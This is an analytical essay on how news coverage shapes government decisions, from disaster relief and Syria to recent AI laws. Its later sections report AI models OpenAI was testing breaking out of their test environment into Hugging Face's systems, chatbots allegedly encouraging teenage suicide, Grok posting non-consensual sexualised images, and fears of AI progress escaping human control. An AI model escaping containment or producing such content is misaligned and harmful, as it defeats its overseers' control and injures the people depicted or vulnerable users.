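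Coverage also depends on the audience. In Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. The preference is reversed in Indian media, where 45 deaths in Bangladesh get as much extra attention as 100 in Italy. The model explains only about a fifth of the variation in coverage, so these figures are illustrations more than forecasts. But they suggest that editors everywhere, not just in the West, favour places to which their audiences have ties.

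### A decision that an ambassador could make alone

News coverage influenced a small decision. The American ambassador in the affected country could declare a disaster if it was too big for the local community to cope with, the people affected wanted help, and responding was in the interest of the United States. The declaration let the embassy spend an initial sum of up to $25,000, a limit that rose to $50,000 in 2002. USAID and the embassy then decided whether to send more. A declaration could lead to much more aid than the initial sum, because some food aid depended on it, and in 2002 other American agencies added an average of four dollars to every dollar the relief office spent. Eisensee and Strömberg measured whether the office sent relief, but not how much.

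Sending troops is a different kind of decision from approving disaster relief. An ambassador could spend $25,000 on relief without persuading the Pentagon, risking soldiers or planning a withdrawal. The relief office's job was to grant some of these requests, and it already had a budget for them. It also faced about 150 disasters a year, and in the many cases where the decision was close, a minute of television could change the outcome. Decisions about sending an army are rarely that close, and when they are, governments have much stronger reasons on each side. The result fits Livingston's and Robinson's view that coverage matters more when the political risk is low, but it does not show whether coverage has any influence when the risk is high.

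The study answers the objection from indexing, that coverage may just reflect what officials already think. The date of the Olympics does not depend on what any official thinks about a flood, so here the news must have influenced the government. Eisensee and Strömberg can't say how it did so. Voters may have demanded action, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken the coverage as a sign that the public cared.

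Interviews by Scott and colleagues suggest that news coverage influences aid mainly through ministers. Officials described ministers who saw a crisis on the national news and wanted something to announce within a day or two. This affected only emergency funds. Most donors commit 70 to 90 percent of their humanitarian budgets in yearly allocations, and officials said that coverage did not influence those because hardly any journalists or politicians paid attention to them. Some gave extra money to crises missing from the news because they assumed other donors were favoring the crises that were covered. Officials regarded media influence as improper, and one said that admitting to it on the record would be "career limiting". Their admission that coverage affected emergency funds is therefore more convincing than their denial that it affected yearly allocations.

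Private donors respond to the news as well. According to *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, an additional 700-word story in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised donations to a typical relief agency by 18 percent of the daily average.

### Preparing for the next storm

Preparing for disasters is usually a better use of money than relief, but politicians have less reason to spend on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward a president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this and argues that legislators underestimate public support. Both could be right if people favour preparedness when asked but it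 is not salient enough to affect their votes.

Media coverage might give local politicians a reason to prepare for disasters. Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, starts from the fact that house buyers take flood walls and storm shelters as a sign that a place is dangerous. A town that depends on property taxes may therefore prefer not to build them, but it has less reason to avoid them once newspapers have reported the danger.

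Magontier tested this in American counties that had received a presidential disaster declaration between 2010 and 2018, and so could apply for federal money to cover at least three quarters of the cost of protection. Here the chance differences in coverage come from the storm's path. A newspaper writes more about a storm that hits a large share of its readers, so two neighbouring postal areas can suffer the same storm but get different amounts of coverage because their residents read different papers. In areas hit by a storm, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure of coverage raised the number of protection projects by 54 percent of the average. Where coverage stayed at its usual level, being hit by a storm made no difference to the number of projects.

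The average was low, about one project a year for every twelve postal areas, so even a 54 percent increase means few extra shelters. A storm that hits most of a paper's readers may also be unusually wide, although Magontier removes much of this problem by comparing areas within the same county and year. The other results fit the explanation well. House sales fell by nearly 2 percent after well-covered storms. The extra projects were visible structures such as storm shelters, while purchases of risky land, which home buyers are less likely to notice, did not clearly increase.

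Coverage had no effect in areas that no storm had hit. Magontier's evidence therefore applies to news of damage that has already happened, and does not support the idea that reporting on a danger will make governments prepare before anyone has been hurt.

### The relief office since 2025

The system that Eisensee and Strömberg studied no longer exists. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that USAID's humanitarian bureau shrank from more than 1,000 people to roughly 50 by July of that year, with those who remained working inside the State Department's refugee bureau. An ambassador could no longer declare a disaster alone. A cable described in Reuters' *State Department refugee office to assume USAID's disaster aid role says cable* required embassies to consult the refugee bureau, which could approve up to $100,000 for the first response.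 In March 2026 the State Department announced a new Bureau of Disaster and Humanitarian Response. Internazionale's *US State Dept forms new humanitarian bureau after foreign aid overhaul* (2026) gives the figures for the new bureau as about 200 officials and roughly $5.4 billion a year.

Moving the decision to Washington could make coverage more influential, by bringing it closer to the politicians whom the news embarrasses, but could also give political interests more weight. The new bureau's first big test came on 24 June 2026, when two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela. Tanis (2026), in *U.S. pledges generous earthquake relief to Venezuela*, reports that the United States promised $150 million and sent search and rescue teams, in marked contrast to its response to the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, which killed more than 3,500 people.

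Both disasters were earthquakes, the type that gets the most coverage, so the type of disaster cannot explain the difference. When the Myanmar earthquake struck, the administration was dismantling USAID. The Council on Foreign Relations' *As Death Toll Spikes, Venezuela's Earthquakes Test U.S. Disaster Relief* (2026) points out that the administration had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January and was working closely with the interim president. Given those political stakes, Washington would probably have sent help to Venezuela even if the Olympics had crowded the disaster out of the news.

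## Syria and later crises: pictures spread by phone and social media

Eisensee and Strömberg could measure the influence of the news because an evening broadcast has a fixed length, so a big story pushes out a small one. Social media have no such limit. After Syria's civil war began in 2011, activists with phones filmed bombings and gas attacks in places few foreign journalists could enter, and people around the world could watch the footage whether or not a network showed it. If governments had ignored distant wars mainly because television had no room for them, this footage should have produced a much stronger CNN effect than the coverage of Bosnia did.

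### Two gas attacks in Syria

On 21 August 2013 the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and at first he favoured air strikes on the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against military action. Two days later Obama said he would first ask a sceptical Congress for approval. Russia then brokered an agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and neither Britain nor the United States attacked.

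On 4 April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, in the rebel-held north-west. About 63 hours later President Trump ordered a strike by dozens of cruise missiles on a Syrian airfield.

Lyse Doucet, the BBC's chief international correspondent, compares the two decisions in *Syria & the CNN Effect* (Doucet, 2018), an essay based largely on interviews with Obama's advisers. Local activists filmed the victims of both attacks and posted the pictures on social media, and news organisations showed them worldwide. The pictures therefore can't explain why only Trump used force, especially as the first attack killed more than ten times as many people as the second.

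Obama had seen the pictures too. His adviser Ben Rhodes told Doucet that film of children suffering from sarin was on the president's mind, and on 10 September Obama asked members of Congress to watch the videos as he argued for a strike that most Americans opposed. Gallup found that support was among the lowest for any intervention it had asked about in twenty years. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the British vote had a "profound impact" in Washington. The British prime minister, David Cameron, reportedly told Obama that he had lost the vote because of Iraq, where both countries had gone to war in 2003 on faulty intelligence.

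A strike also seemed riskier in 2013. Obama had told Assad to step down in 2011, so a strike could have looked like the start of a campaign to remove him. Obama kept asking how it would end, and some officials warned that Russia and Iran would respond to any American move with a bigger one. The Trump administration had said a week before the attack on Khan Shaykhun that removing Assad was not a priority. That made a limited strike easier to order, and Trump's staff offered him one large enough to send a signal but, they thought, too small to widen the war.

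Obama said in 2016 that he had avoided watching television throughout his eight years in office. Trump reportedly first saw the pictures on the Fox News morning programme *Fox & Friends*, and he kept bringing them up with his staff. In 2013 he had repeatedly posted that Obama should not attack Syria. The political scientist Daniel Drezner knew that most studies had found little evidence for the CNN effect, but guaranteed that it explained this strike. Matt Baum of the Harvard Kennedy School thought that a president who watches television news closely and responds to it in public might be directly influenced by it, but that nobody knew whether coverage had caused this decision.

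Trump had other motives. He told aides that Obama had looked weak in 2013, and he wanted successes as his hundredth day in office approached. The pictures may have changed his mind or given him an occasion to do what already suited him, and he might not have known which.

Robinson's model fits 2013 fairly well. It predicts that when policy is uncertain but coverage does not favor intervention, as in 2013, the coverage will reflect the dispute among officials without deciding it. The Pew Research Center found that American cable channels gave the largest part of their Syria coverage to the debate over military involvement. Stories with a humanitarian focus were most common on Al Jazeera America, where they made up only 6 percent.

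It explains less about the 2017 strike. According to the History News Network, only 54 hours passed between Trump seeing the pictures and the strike, which left critics little time to make inaction embarrassing. If the pictures caused the strike, they probably did so through Trump's own reaction, the weaker kind of influence that Robinson deliberately sets aside.

The strike did not change the course of the war. Smaller chemical attacks followed, and Trump's administration went back to focusing on the extremist group Islamic State. Doucet called the strike a one-off, but in April 2018, after another reported chemical attack, Trump launched a second limited strike, this time with Britain and France.

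### Constant pressure and disputed pictures

Doucet's interviews suggest that the pictures influenced Obama more slowly. His advisers described years of pressure from the press, Congress, allies and much of his own cabinet to do something. Some said this pressure eventually led him to approve a covert programme to arm and train rebels, which he doubted would work and which reportedly cost $1 billion a year. One official said that a training programme let the government "point to something". Gowing's officials had described the same motive in Bosnia, where it led to flights for injured children. In Syria it may have contributed to the decision to arm rebels. However, Obama's advisers have a reason to blame outside pressure for a programme that failed. They also told Doucet that it had other purposes, such as helping the rebels protect themselves and limiting the growth of hard-line Islamist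 groups.

Kobani was the only battle in which several American officials thought cameras had made a difference, and it was a conventional television story. Islamic State besieged the Kurdish-held town on the Turkish border in September 2014, and network correspondents filmed the fighting day after day from the Turkish side. Philip Gordon, then Obama's adviser on the Middle East, said the United States acted there partly because people asked more questions about the town than about villages nobody was watching. But the military was also looking for local forces to fight Islamic State and already valued the Kurds.

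Officials needed time to check phone footage, a delay that film from a network's own crew mostly avoided, and meanwhile Russia and the Syrian government published their own pictures and explanations. In 2016 a photograph of Omran Daqneesh, a dazed and bloodied five-year-old in an ambulance in Aleppo, spread around the world. Kerry took a copy into his talks with the Russian foreign minister. Russian, Chinese and Syrian state media called it propaganda, and critics accused the photographer of staging it and pointed out that he had posed with rebels who had beheaded a child. ECFR's *The 'CNN Effect' Dies in Syria*, an extract from an article in The Atlantic, quotes the view that so much information, often impossible to verify, adds to a sense of hopelessness. Reporters who did get into Syria were discouraged too. Arwa Damon of CNN, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, wished she could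 have taken the decision-makers there to see the suffering.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a three-year-old Syrian Kurdish boy named Alan Kurdi drowned as his family tried to reach the Greek island of Kos from Turkey. More than 20 million people saw a photograph of his body on social media, and the next day it was on front pages around the world. By then, Syria's war had killed at least 250,000 people.

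The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues (2017) measured the public's response with Google searches and with donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. Searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", a common misspelling of the boy's name, rose sharply, then declined over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. Average daily donations to the fund, excluding single gifts of more than a million kronor, rose 55-fold, from 34,284 kronor in the week before the photograph to 1,908,437 in the week after. They fell to 404,626 in the second week and to 57,990 by the sixth, which was not reliably different from the level before the photograph.

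The researchers had no comparison group, and the photograph was not the only refugee news that week. Thousands of people were stranded at a Budapest railway station, and some set off for Austria on foot. Still, donations are unlikely to have risen 55-fold without the picture. Some of the generosity also lasted. Sign-ups for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and the researchers report that only 0.02 percent of these donors had cancelled by January. That would be less than one person, so the correct figure is probably 2 percent, which is still very low.

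Government decisions are harder to credit to the photograph, because several of the most famous ones came before it.

| 2015 | Britain | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21–25 August | | The refugee office largely stops returning Syrians to the first EU country they reached |
| 31 August | | Chancellor Angela Merkel says "We can do this"; her office decides not to turn back trains carrying refugees |
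| 2 September, hours before the photograph | Cameron says that taking more and more refugees is not the answer | |
| 4 September | Cameron promises to take thousands more Syrians | |
| Night of 4–5 September | | Merkel agrees to admit refugees stranded in Hungary |
| 7 September | Cameron sets the number at up to 20,000 over the rest of the Parliament | |
| 13 September | | Germany reintroduces border controls |

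Britain offers better evidence of the photograph's influence. Campaigners had pressed the government for years, and the Refugee Council says that ministers set up a resettlement scheme for vulnerable Syrians in January 2014 only after considerable pressure. The UK government's *Syria refugees* reports that the scheme had brought in just 216 people by September 2015, while almost 5,000 other Syrians had received protection through the ordinary asylum system. *David Cameron* (Chakelian, 2015) reports remarks Cameron made on 2 September, the day the photograph appeared, that show his policy at the time. The New Arab's *Image of Aylan Kurdi piles pressure on UK's Cameron* (2015) describes the criticism he faced the next day, and by 4 September he had given way.

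Researchers rarely have a public statement of a leader's position from so soon before a famous picture. In Parliament three days later, Cameron said that the whole country had been "deeply moved by the heart-breaking images". Hansard's *Syria* (2015), the official record of the debate, shows that he also kept much of his old position. Britain would choose refugees from camps in the Middle East and take none of those who had already reached Greece or Italy. He still said that taking in refugees, however many, would not solve the problem of Syria. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, asked whether taking 20,000 refugees over a Parliament meant taking only 4,000 that year. The photograph probably made Britain take many more Syrians than it otherwise would have, but Cameron fitted the increase into an existing scheme.

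In Germany, by contrast, policy began to change before the photograph. EIN's *Germany suspends Dublin Regulation procedures for asylum seekers from Syria* dates the refugee office's internal instruction on the suspension to 21 August, twelve days before the photograph. When the office confirmed the policy on Twitter on 25 August, Merkel did not know about it. Only her decision to admit the refugees from Hungary came after the photograph.

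*Angela Merkel's Policy towards Refugees (2015)*, a chronology from the newspaper *Die Zeit* published in translation by German History in Documents and Images, explains that decision without mentioning the photograph. Refugees were walking along Hungarian highways and railway tracks towards Germany. Merkel suspected that there would soon be pictures of refugees who had been run over, or of police using force on desperate people. One member of her cabinet said Europe could not let itself be associated with such images. If that account is right, the prospect of these pictures influenced her more clearly than the photograph did.

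Canada resettled about 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. According to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*, the photograph helped make refugees an issue in Canada's election that October. The paper also cites a survey in which 83 percent of Canadians who sponsored refugees privately said the boy's death had influenced them. The survey covered only people who had become involved, so it can't show how many others saw the picture and did nothing.

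Much larger losses of life at sea did not have the same effect afterwards. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* points out that the drowning of 700 refugees on 26 May 2016 received far less coverage and brought no comparable response from politicians. Slovic and colleagues think that people feel more for one identifiable victim than for many. This may partly explain the difference, but by May 2016 European governments had also spent months trying to reduce the number of arrivals.

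### Nigeria and a Fox News segment

Ten years later a president reacted to television again. On Friday 31 October 2025, Trump saw a Fox News report about Islamist groups attacking Christians in Nigeria while he was flying to Florida, according to two sources cited in *Trump saw a segment on Fox News* (Treene, Liptak and Britzky, CNN, 2025). One of them said it angered him immediately. Soon after landing he posted that Christianity faced an "existential threat" in Nigeria and put the country on an American list of violators of religious freedom. The next day he said he had ordered the Pentagon to plan for possible military action, according to *Trump threatens military action in Nigeria over Christian persecution claims* (Michigan Public, 2025).

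The threat surprised the military. Officers at the Africa Command had to return to headquarters in Germany to work out what the president might want them to do.

The White House said that Trump had been following the subject and was already thinking of posting about it. His record makes this believable. He had raised the killing of Christians with Nigeria's president in 2018 and put the country on the same list in 2020, before the Biden administration removed it. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to require the State Department to put it back. *Christian, Republican lobbyists said to push Trump on Nigeria* (Chivers, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Christian activists and Republican lawmakers had campaigned for years for Trump to act.

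Some of the campaign's evidence was poor. The New York Times' *The Screwdriver Salesman Behind Trump's Airstrikes in Nigeria* (2026) profiles Emeka Umeagbalasi, a shopkeeper and activist whose research Cruz and other Republicans had cited. Umeagbalasi said that more than 7,000 Christians had died in the first seven months of 2025. An independent monitoring group counted about 6,700 deaths in that period, including insurgents and soldiers, and recorded only 3,000 of the dead as civilians. Umeagbalasi told the newspaper that he often did not verify his data and usually assumed a victim's religion from the place of the attack. Armed groups in Nigeria have killed many Christians and many Muslims. Activists who reduced several overlapping conflicts to a campaign against Christians made it easier to justify bombing. The opposite happened in Rwanda, where reporters who mistook a genocide for a civil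 war made it easier for governments to stay out.

The strikes came on 25 December, eight weeks after the broadcast. American missiles hit two apparent Islamic State camps in the north-western state of Sokoto, and a Pentagon official quoted in *US launches strikes against Islamic State group in Nigeria after attacks* (Weissert, 2025) said that Nigeria had cooperated. The targets do not fit the original complaint very well. CSIS's *Why Did the United States Conduct Strikes in Nigeria?* notes that such groups were fairly new to the north-west and accounted for less of its violence than banditry and fighting between farmers and herders. The Africa Command said it also aimed to protect Americans, a reason it had given for strikes in Somalia.

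The broadcast very probably caused Trump to make his threats that weekend rather than later, an accelerant effect. The broadcast explains the strikes less well, because by December the two governments were working together against a common enemy. Chatham House's *How Nigeria flipped the script on Trump* (2026) credits Nigeria with skilfully keeping good relations with Washington. In June 2026, Trump said the strikes had stopped the mass killing of Christians (Agbo, *Insecurity*, 2026). That would be surprising, since CSIS had expected them to set the armed groups back temporarily at most.

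A cable channel reached the president, and social media mattered because he used them to announce a policy before his own military had heard of it. Phone pictures played no obvious part in these events.

### Gaza since 2023

On 7 October 2023 gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Over the next two years Israel's campaign in Gaza killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Israel did not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently, so Palestinian reporters and residents supplied most of the pictures. *It matters what you see* notes that Hamas and Israeli military leaders both acknowledged using graphic images to show the other side's atrocities and win public support. In *Seeing Gaza* (2024), the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd writes that the immediacy of the images from Gaza brought thousands of people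 onto the streets, and she compares the images to pictures from the Vietnam War.

The central American policy changed little. Presidents Biden and Trump both continued to supply Israel with weapons, and their governments vetoed several Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire. In Robinson's terms the policy was fairly certain, and it rested on a long alliance and on both presidents' view that Israel was entitled to fight Hamas after the October attack. The coverage also did not create pressure in a single direction, because Americans saw Israeli hostages and their families as well as Palestinian victims.

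US policy did change in small ways. In 2024 Biden ordered airdrops of food and a floating pier for aid, and he held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs, which Trump released in January 2025. That July, as pictures of starving children spread, a reporter asked Trump whether he agreed with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that nobody in Gaza was starving. Trump said that, based on television, he did not particularly agree, because the children looked very hungry. He promised food distribution centres but did not stop supplying weapons to Israel.

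In October 2025 Trump pressed Israel and Hamas into a ceasefire. The pictures from Gaza may have contributed by making the war harder to defend. But Trump also wanted to free the hostages and get credit for ending a war. A month earlier, Israel had angered him by bombing Qatar, an American ally that was mediating the talks.

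## AI harms with identifiable victims: chatbots, children and fake sexual images

The photograph of Alan Kurdi changed British policy within two days, probably in part because it showed a single, named child. Some AI harms also have identifiable victims, such as a schoolgirl whose classmate made a fake nude picture of her, or a boy who killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot. In 2025 and 2026, two American laws, a European ban and several investigations followed such stories. Acting on them was much less risky than sending troops, and few politicians wanted to defend the other side. If Livingston and Robinson are right that coverage matters more when the political risk is low, its influence should be easy to find here. But in several of these cases somebody had written much of the remedy before the story broke, which makes that influence harder to find.

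### The Take It Down Act

In 2023 a student at a high school in Aledo, Texas, took ordinary photographs of several classmates, used software to make the classmates look naked, and posted the results on Snapchat. The parents could get neither the school nor the sheriff to act, and three of the victims changed schools. Months later Senator Ted Cruz contacted Snapchat, and the company took the pictures down within an hour. Cruz said getting such pictures removed should not require a phone call from a senator.

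| Date | Victims and coverage | Congress and the president |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | | Congress lets victims of non-consensual intimate images sue; Senator Amy Klobuchar proposes stronger criminal penalties |
| 2023 | The Aledo pictures | |
| January 2024 | Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X; one post gets 47 million views | |
| June 2024 | A Texas television station interviews an Aledo mother | Cruz introduces the Take It Down Act |
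| September 2024 | | Senator Cory Booker blocks a quick vote and asks for changes |
| December 2024 | | The Senate passes the bill; the House runs out of time |
| February to April 2025 | | The Senate passes it again; the House passes it by 409 to 2 |
| 19 May 2025 | | President Trump signs it |

Lawmakers had proposed or passed much of the remedy before the story appeared. Representative Jackie Speier had proposed making it a federal crime to distribute such images in 2016, and states had been passing their own laws for about twelve years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress. But Texas had a law on fake videos and none on altered photographs, and the federal right to sue did not clearly cover fakes. Cruz's bill explicitly covered fakes and set a deadline for websites to remove images.

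The dates are not evidence that a wave of coverage forced Congress to act. The Swift pictures, by far the most famous case, appeared five months before Cruz introduced the bill and almost sixteen months before Trump signed it. The Aledo case very probably put the problem on Cruz's agenda, though he may have heard about it from the families rather than the news. After that, coverage mostly accompanied the bill, which already had sponsors in both parties and later gained the support of the first lady, Melania Trump, though the victims' stories did make it awkward to oppose.

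The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. For adult victims, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that mainly host their users' material must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. Congress assigned enforcement of the removal rule to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, instead of creating a new agency. Most of the cost therefore falls on the platforms, which had until May 2026 to prepare. The FTC has since said it is monitoring compliance and investigating violations.

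Most of the criticism concerns the 48-hour rule. Some groups told Congress that platforms would delete lawful material and that the people who posted it would have no way to challenge the decision. Civil liberties groups added that people could file false complaints, and that encrypted messaging providers might have to weaken their encryption to comply. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the technology industry's support for the law "shortsighted" because the law threatens any service that hosts other people's content.

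Supporters can reply that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, and that Booker's objection gave the Senate time to amend the bill. This defends the criminal offences well but does little to defend the removal rule, which the state laws did not contain. The Congressional Research Service also points out a possible drafting flaw. The criminal sections name "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal sections mention only "intimate visual depictions". A court could therefore decide that the 48-hour deadline does not apply to fakes, which would leave it no help to a girl in the position of the Aledo students, though the Act's definitions also support the opposite reading.

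### Teenage suicides and California's SB 243

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Both lawsuits made national news.

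| Date | Reports and hearings | California's bill, SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| 30 January 2025 | | Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduce the bill |
| June 2025 | | The state Senate passes it |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
| 10–11 September 2025 | | The Assembly passes it by 59 to 1; the Senate accepts the changes by 33 to 3 |
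| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify to a US Senate subcommittee | |
| 13 October 2025 | | Governor Gavin Newsom signs it |

Bellan (2025), in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*, writes that the bill "gained momentum" after Raine's death. But the public did not hear about Raine until late August, when the bill had already passed one chamber. The final votes came about two weeks later, in the last week of the legislative session, when a bill that had got that far would normally have come to a vote anyway. The lawsuit therefore did not determine when the votes took place, though it may have won over some doubtful members.

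Setzer's case is more likely than Raine's to have had an agenda-setting effect. Padilla and Becker introduced the bill three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York also passed a law on such chatbots earlier in 2025. Legislators in both states were therefore working on the problem after Setzer's case but before Raine's was in the news.

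The California law applies to any company that offers a "companion chatbot" in the state, meaning roughly one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Bellan's examples include Meta, OpenAI and small companies such as Replika. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a person. They must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must give extra notifications and limit sexually explicit material. Operators must also report to the state every year, starting in July 2027, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time, but the law's costs are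 modest for companies of OpenAI's size.

Critics who wanted California to do more had a stronger case than those who thought it was acting too fast. *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (Lecher, 2025) reports that the bill had divided the technology industry and child safety groups. Newsom vetoed another bill, supported by child advocates, that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. He said it could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

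The deaths were an argument for both bills, and the governor chose the one that required less of the companies. Some of its requirements also seem poorly matched to the cases. A notice that ChatGPT is not human would probably have done little to help Raine. The suicide procedure is much closer to what the parents complained of, and the annual reports should eventually show how often companies refer users to crisis services. Legislators had little data on this new problem, so these two provisions are a reasonable defence of starting with limited rules.

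### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. News reports described this as early as May 2025, but officials did little, and by late December it had become a craze. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year, according to Computer Weekly. People wore "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images; 81 percent of those were of people presenting as women, and some showed children.

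| Date | Reports and victims | Officials and X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January 2026 | Reports spread around the world | French ministers refer the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, describes fakes made from her photographs, one of them a childhood picture | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 9–11 January | | X limits Grok's picture replies to paying users; Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
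| 12 January | | Ofcom opens an investigation; Britain announces that a law against making such images will take effect that week |
| 14 January | | California opens an investigation; X says it will stop Grok undressing real people |
| 26 January | | The European Union announces an investigation |
| 7 May | | EU negotiators agree to ban "nudification" systems |
| 2 December | | The ban takes effect |

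The influence of coverage is much easier to see here. Grok could already undress people in photos in May, and governments acted within days of the story becoming world news in January. The number of images had also risen enormously, which explains part of the reaction, but the increase alone would not have required any regulator to open an investigation within a week. Newspapers were reporting new examples every day, and Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called the images disgraceful and said that all options were on the table.

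Britain's new offence is a good example of the accelerant effect. Parliament had approved it in 2025, but the government had not brought it into force. In the second week of January, ministers announced they would do so within days.

The European ban looks more like an agenda-setting effect, since the European Commission had not proposed one. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock* (2026), the Commission put forward its amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 19 November 2025, before the craze began. They were mainly meant to simplify the rules, and gave companies up to 16 extra months to meet some of them. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release from March 2026, shows that members of Parliament added the ban. They might have added something similar later without Grok, because apps built to undress people in images had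 existed for years. It also helped that a bill was already going through Parliament and that it gave companies a delay they wanted.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers companies that sell systems made for producing such images or systems without reasonable safeguards against it. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

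The measures X announced did not fully stop the images. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that on the morning after the announcement Grok could still put real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok within about three weeks. In February Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. The article also cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures even when users said the people in them had not consented.

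In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item", yet by one estimate Grok later produced at least 23,000 such images. The Commission's investigation of X was still open when the new ban took effect.

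Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the ban through Parliament, defends it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* by arguing that these apps exist to humiliate real people, overwhelmingly women. A better answer to Vergnolle is that the two laws cover different companies. Only the largest platforms must carry out the risk assessments, while the ban also applies to a small developer whose only product makes fake nude images of people. But Vergnolle is right about X, because the EU already had a suitable law in January and has not finished using it.

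### The FTC's subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC can already investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive, so it needed no new law. It had also used existing powers in September 2025 to order seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots.

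The subpoenas followed months of alarming news. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 September the news site Axios reported that AI companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. Four days later the FTC confirmed its investigation. But Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation had started before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the Hugging Face breach, the most famous incident, cannot have caused it. The September reports may have sped up or widened the subpoenas, or the agency may have already reached that stage of its investigation.

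The July and September incidents also lacked a victim like Setzer or St. Clair, since the best known of them harmed a company. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had little sympathy for the industry's warnings and accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Consumer protection law let him pursue the same firms without accepting their view of the danger. The law is poorly suited to this purpose because it mainly covers companies that mislead or harm their customers, and a model that escapes from a test may do neither. But the FTC could use it at once, while proposed laws on the most advanced AI were still waiting in Congress. The subpoenas required two companies to hand over documents, but did not require either to change a model.

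## Warnings of fast AI progress, 2023 to 2026: attention and decisions

Legislators took up the cases of Sewell Setzer and the Aledo students after the harm was done, but the gravest warnings about AI concern harm that nobody has suffered yet. Many of these warnings come from the people who build it. The central fear is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, explain that this could happen by the summer of 2027 on some estimates, and that it would greatly speed up AI progress and might put that progress beyond human control. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, cite an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks the pace of improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because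 AI now speeds up the company's own work. All three journalists write for Transformer, a newsletter whose editorials favour strong regulation.

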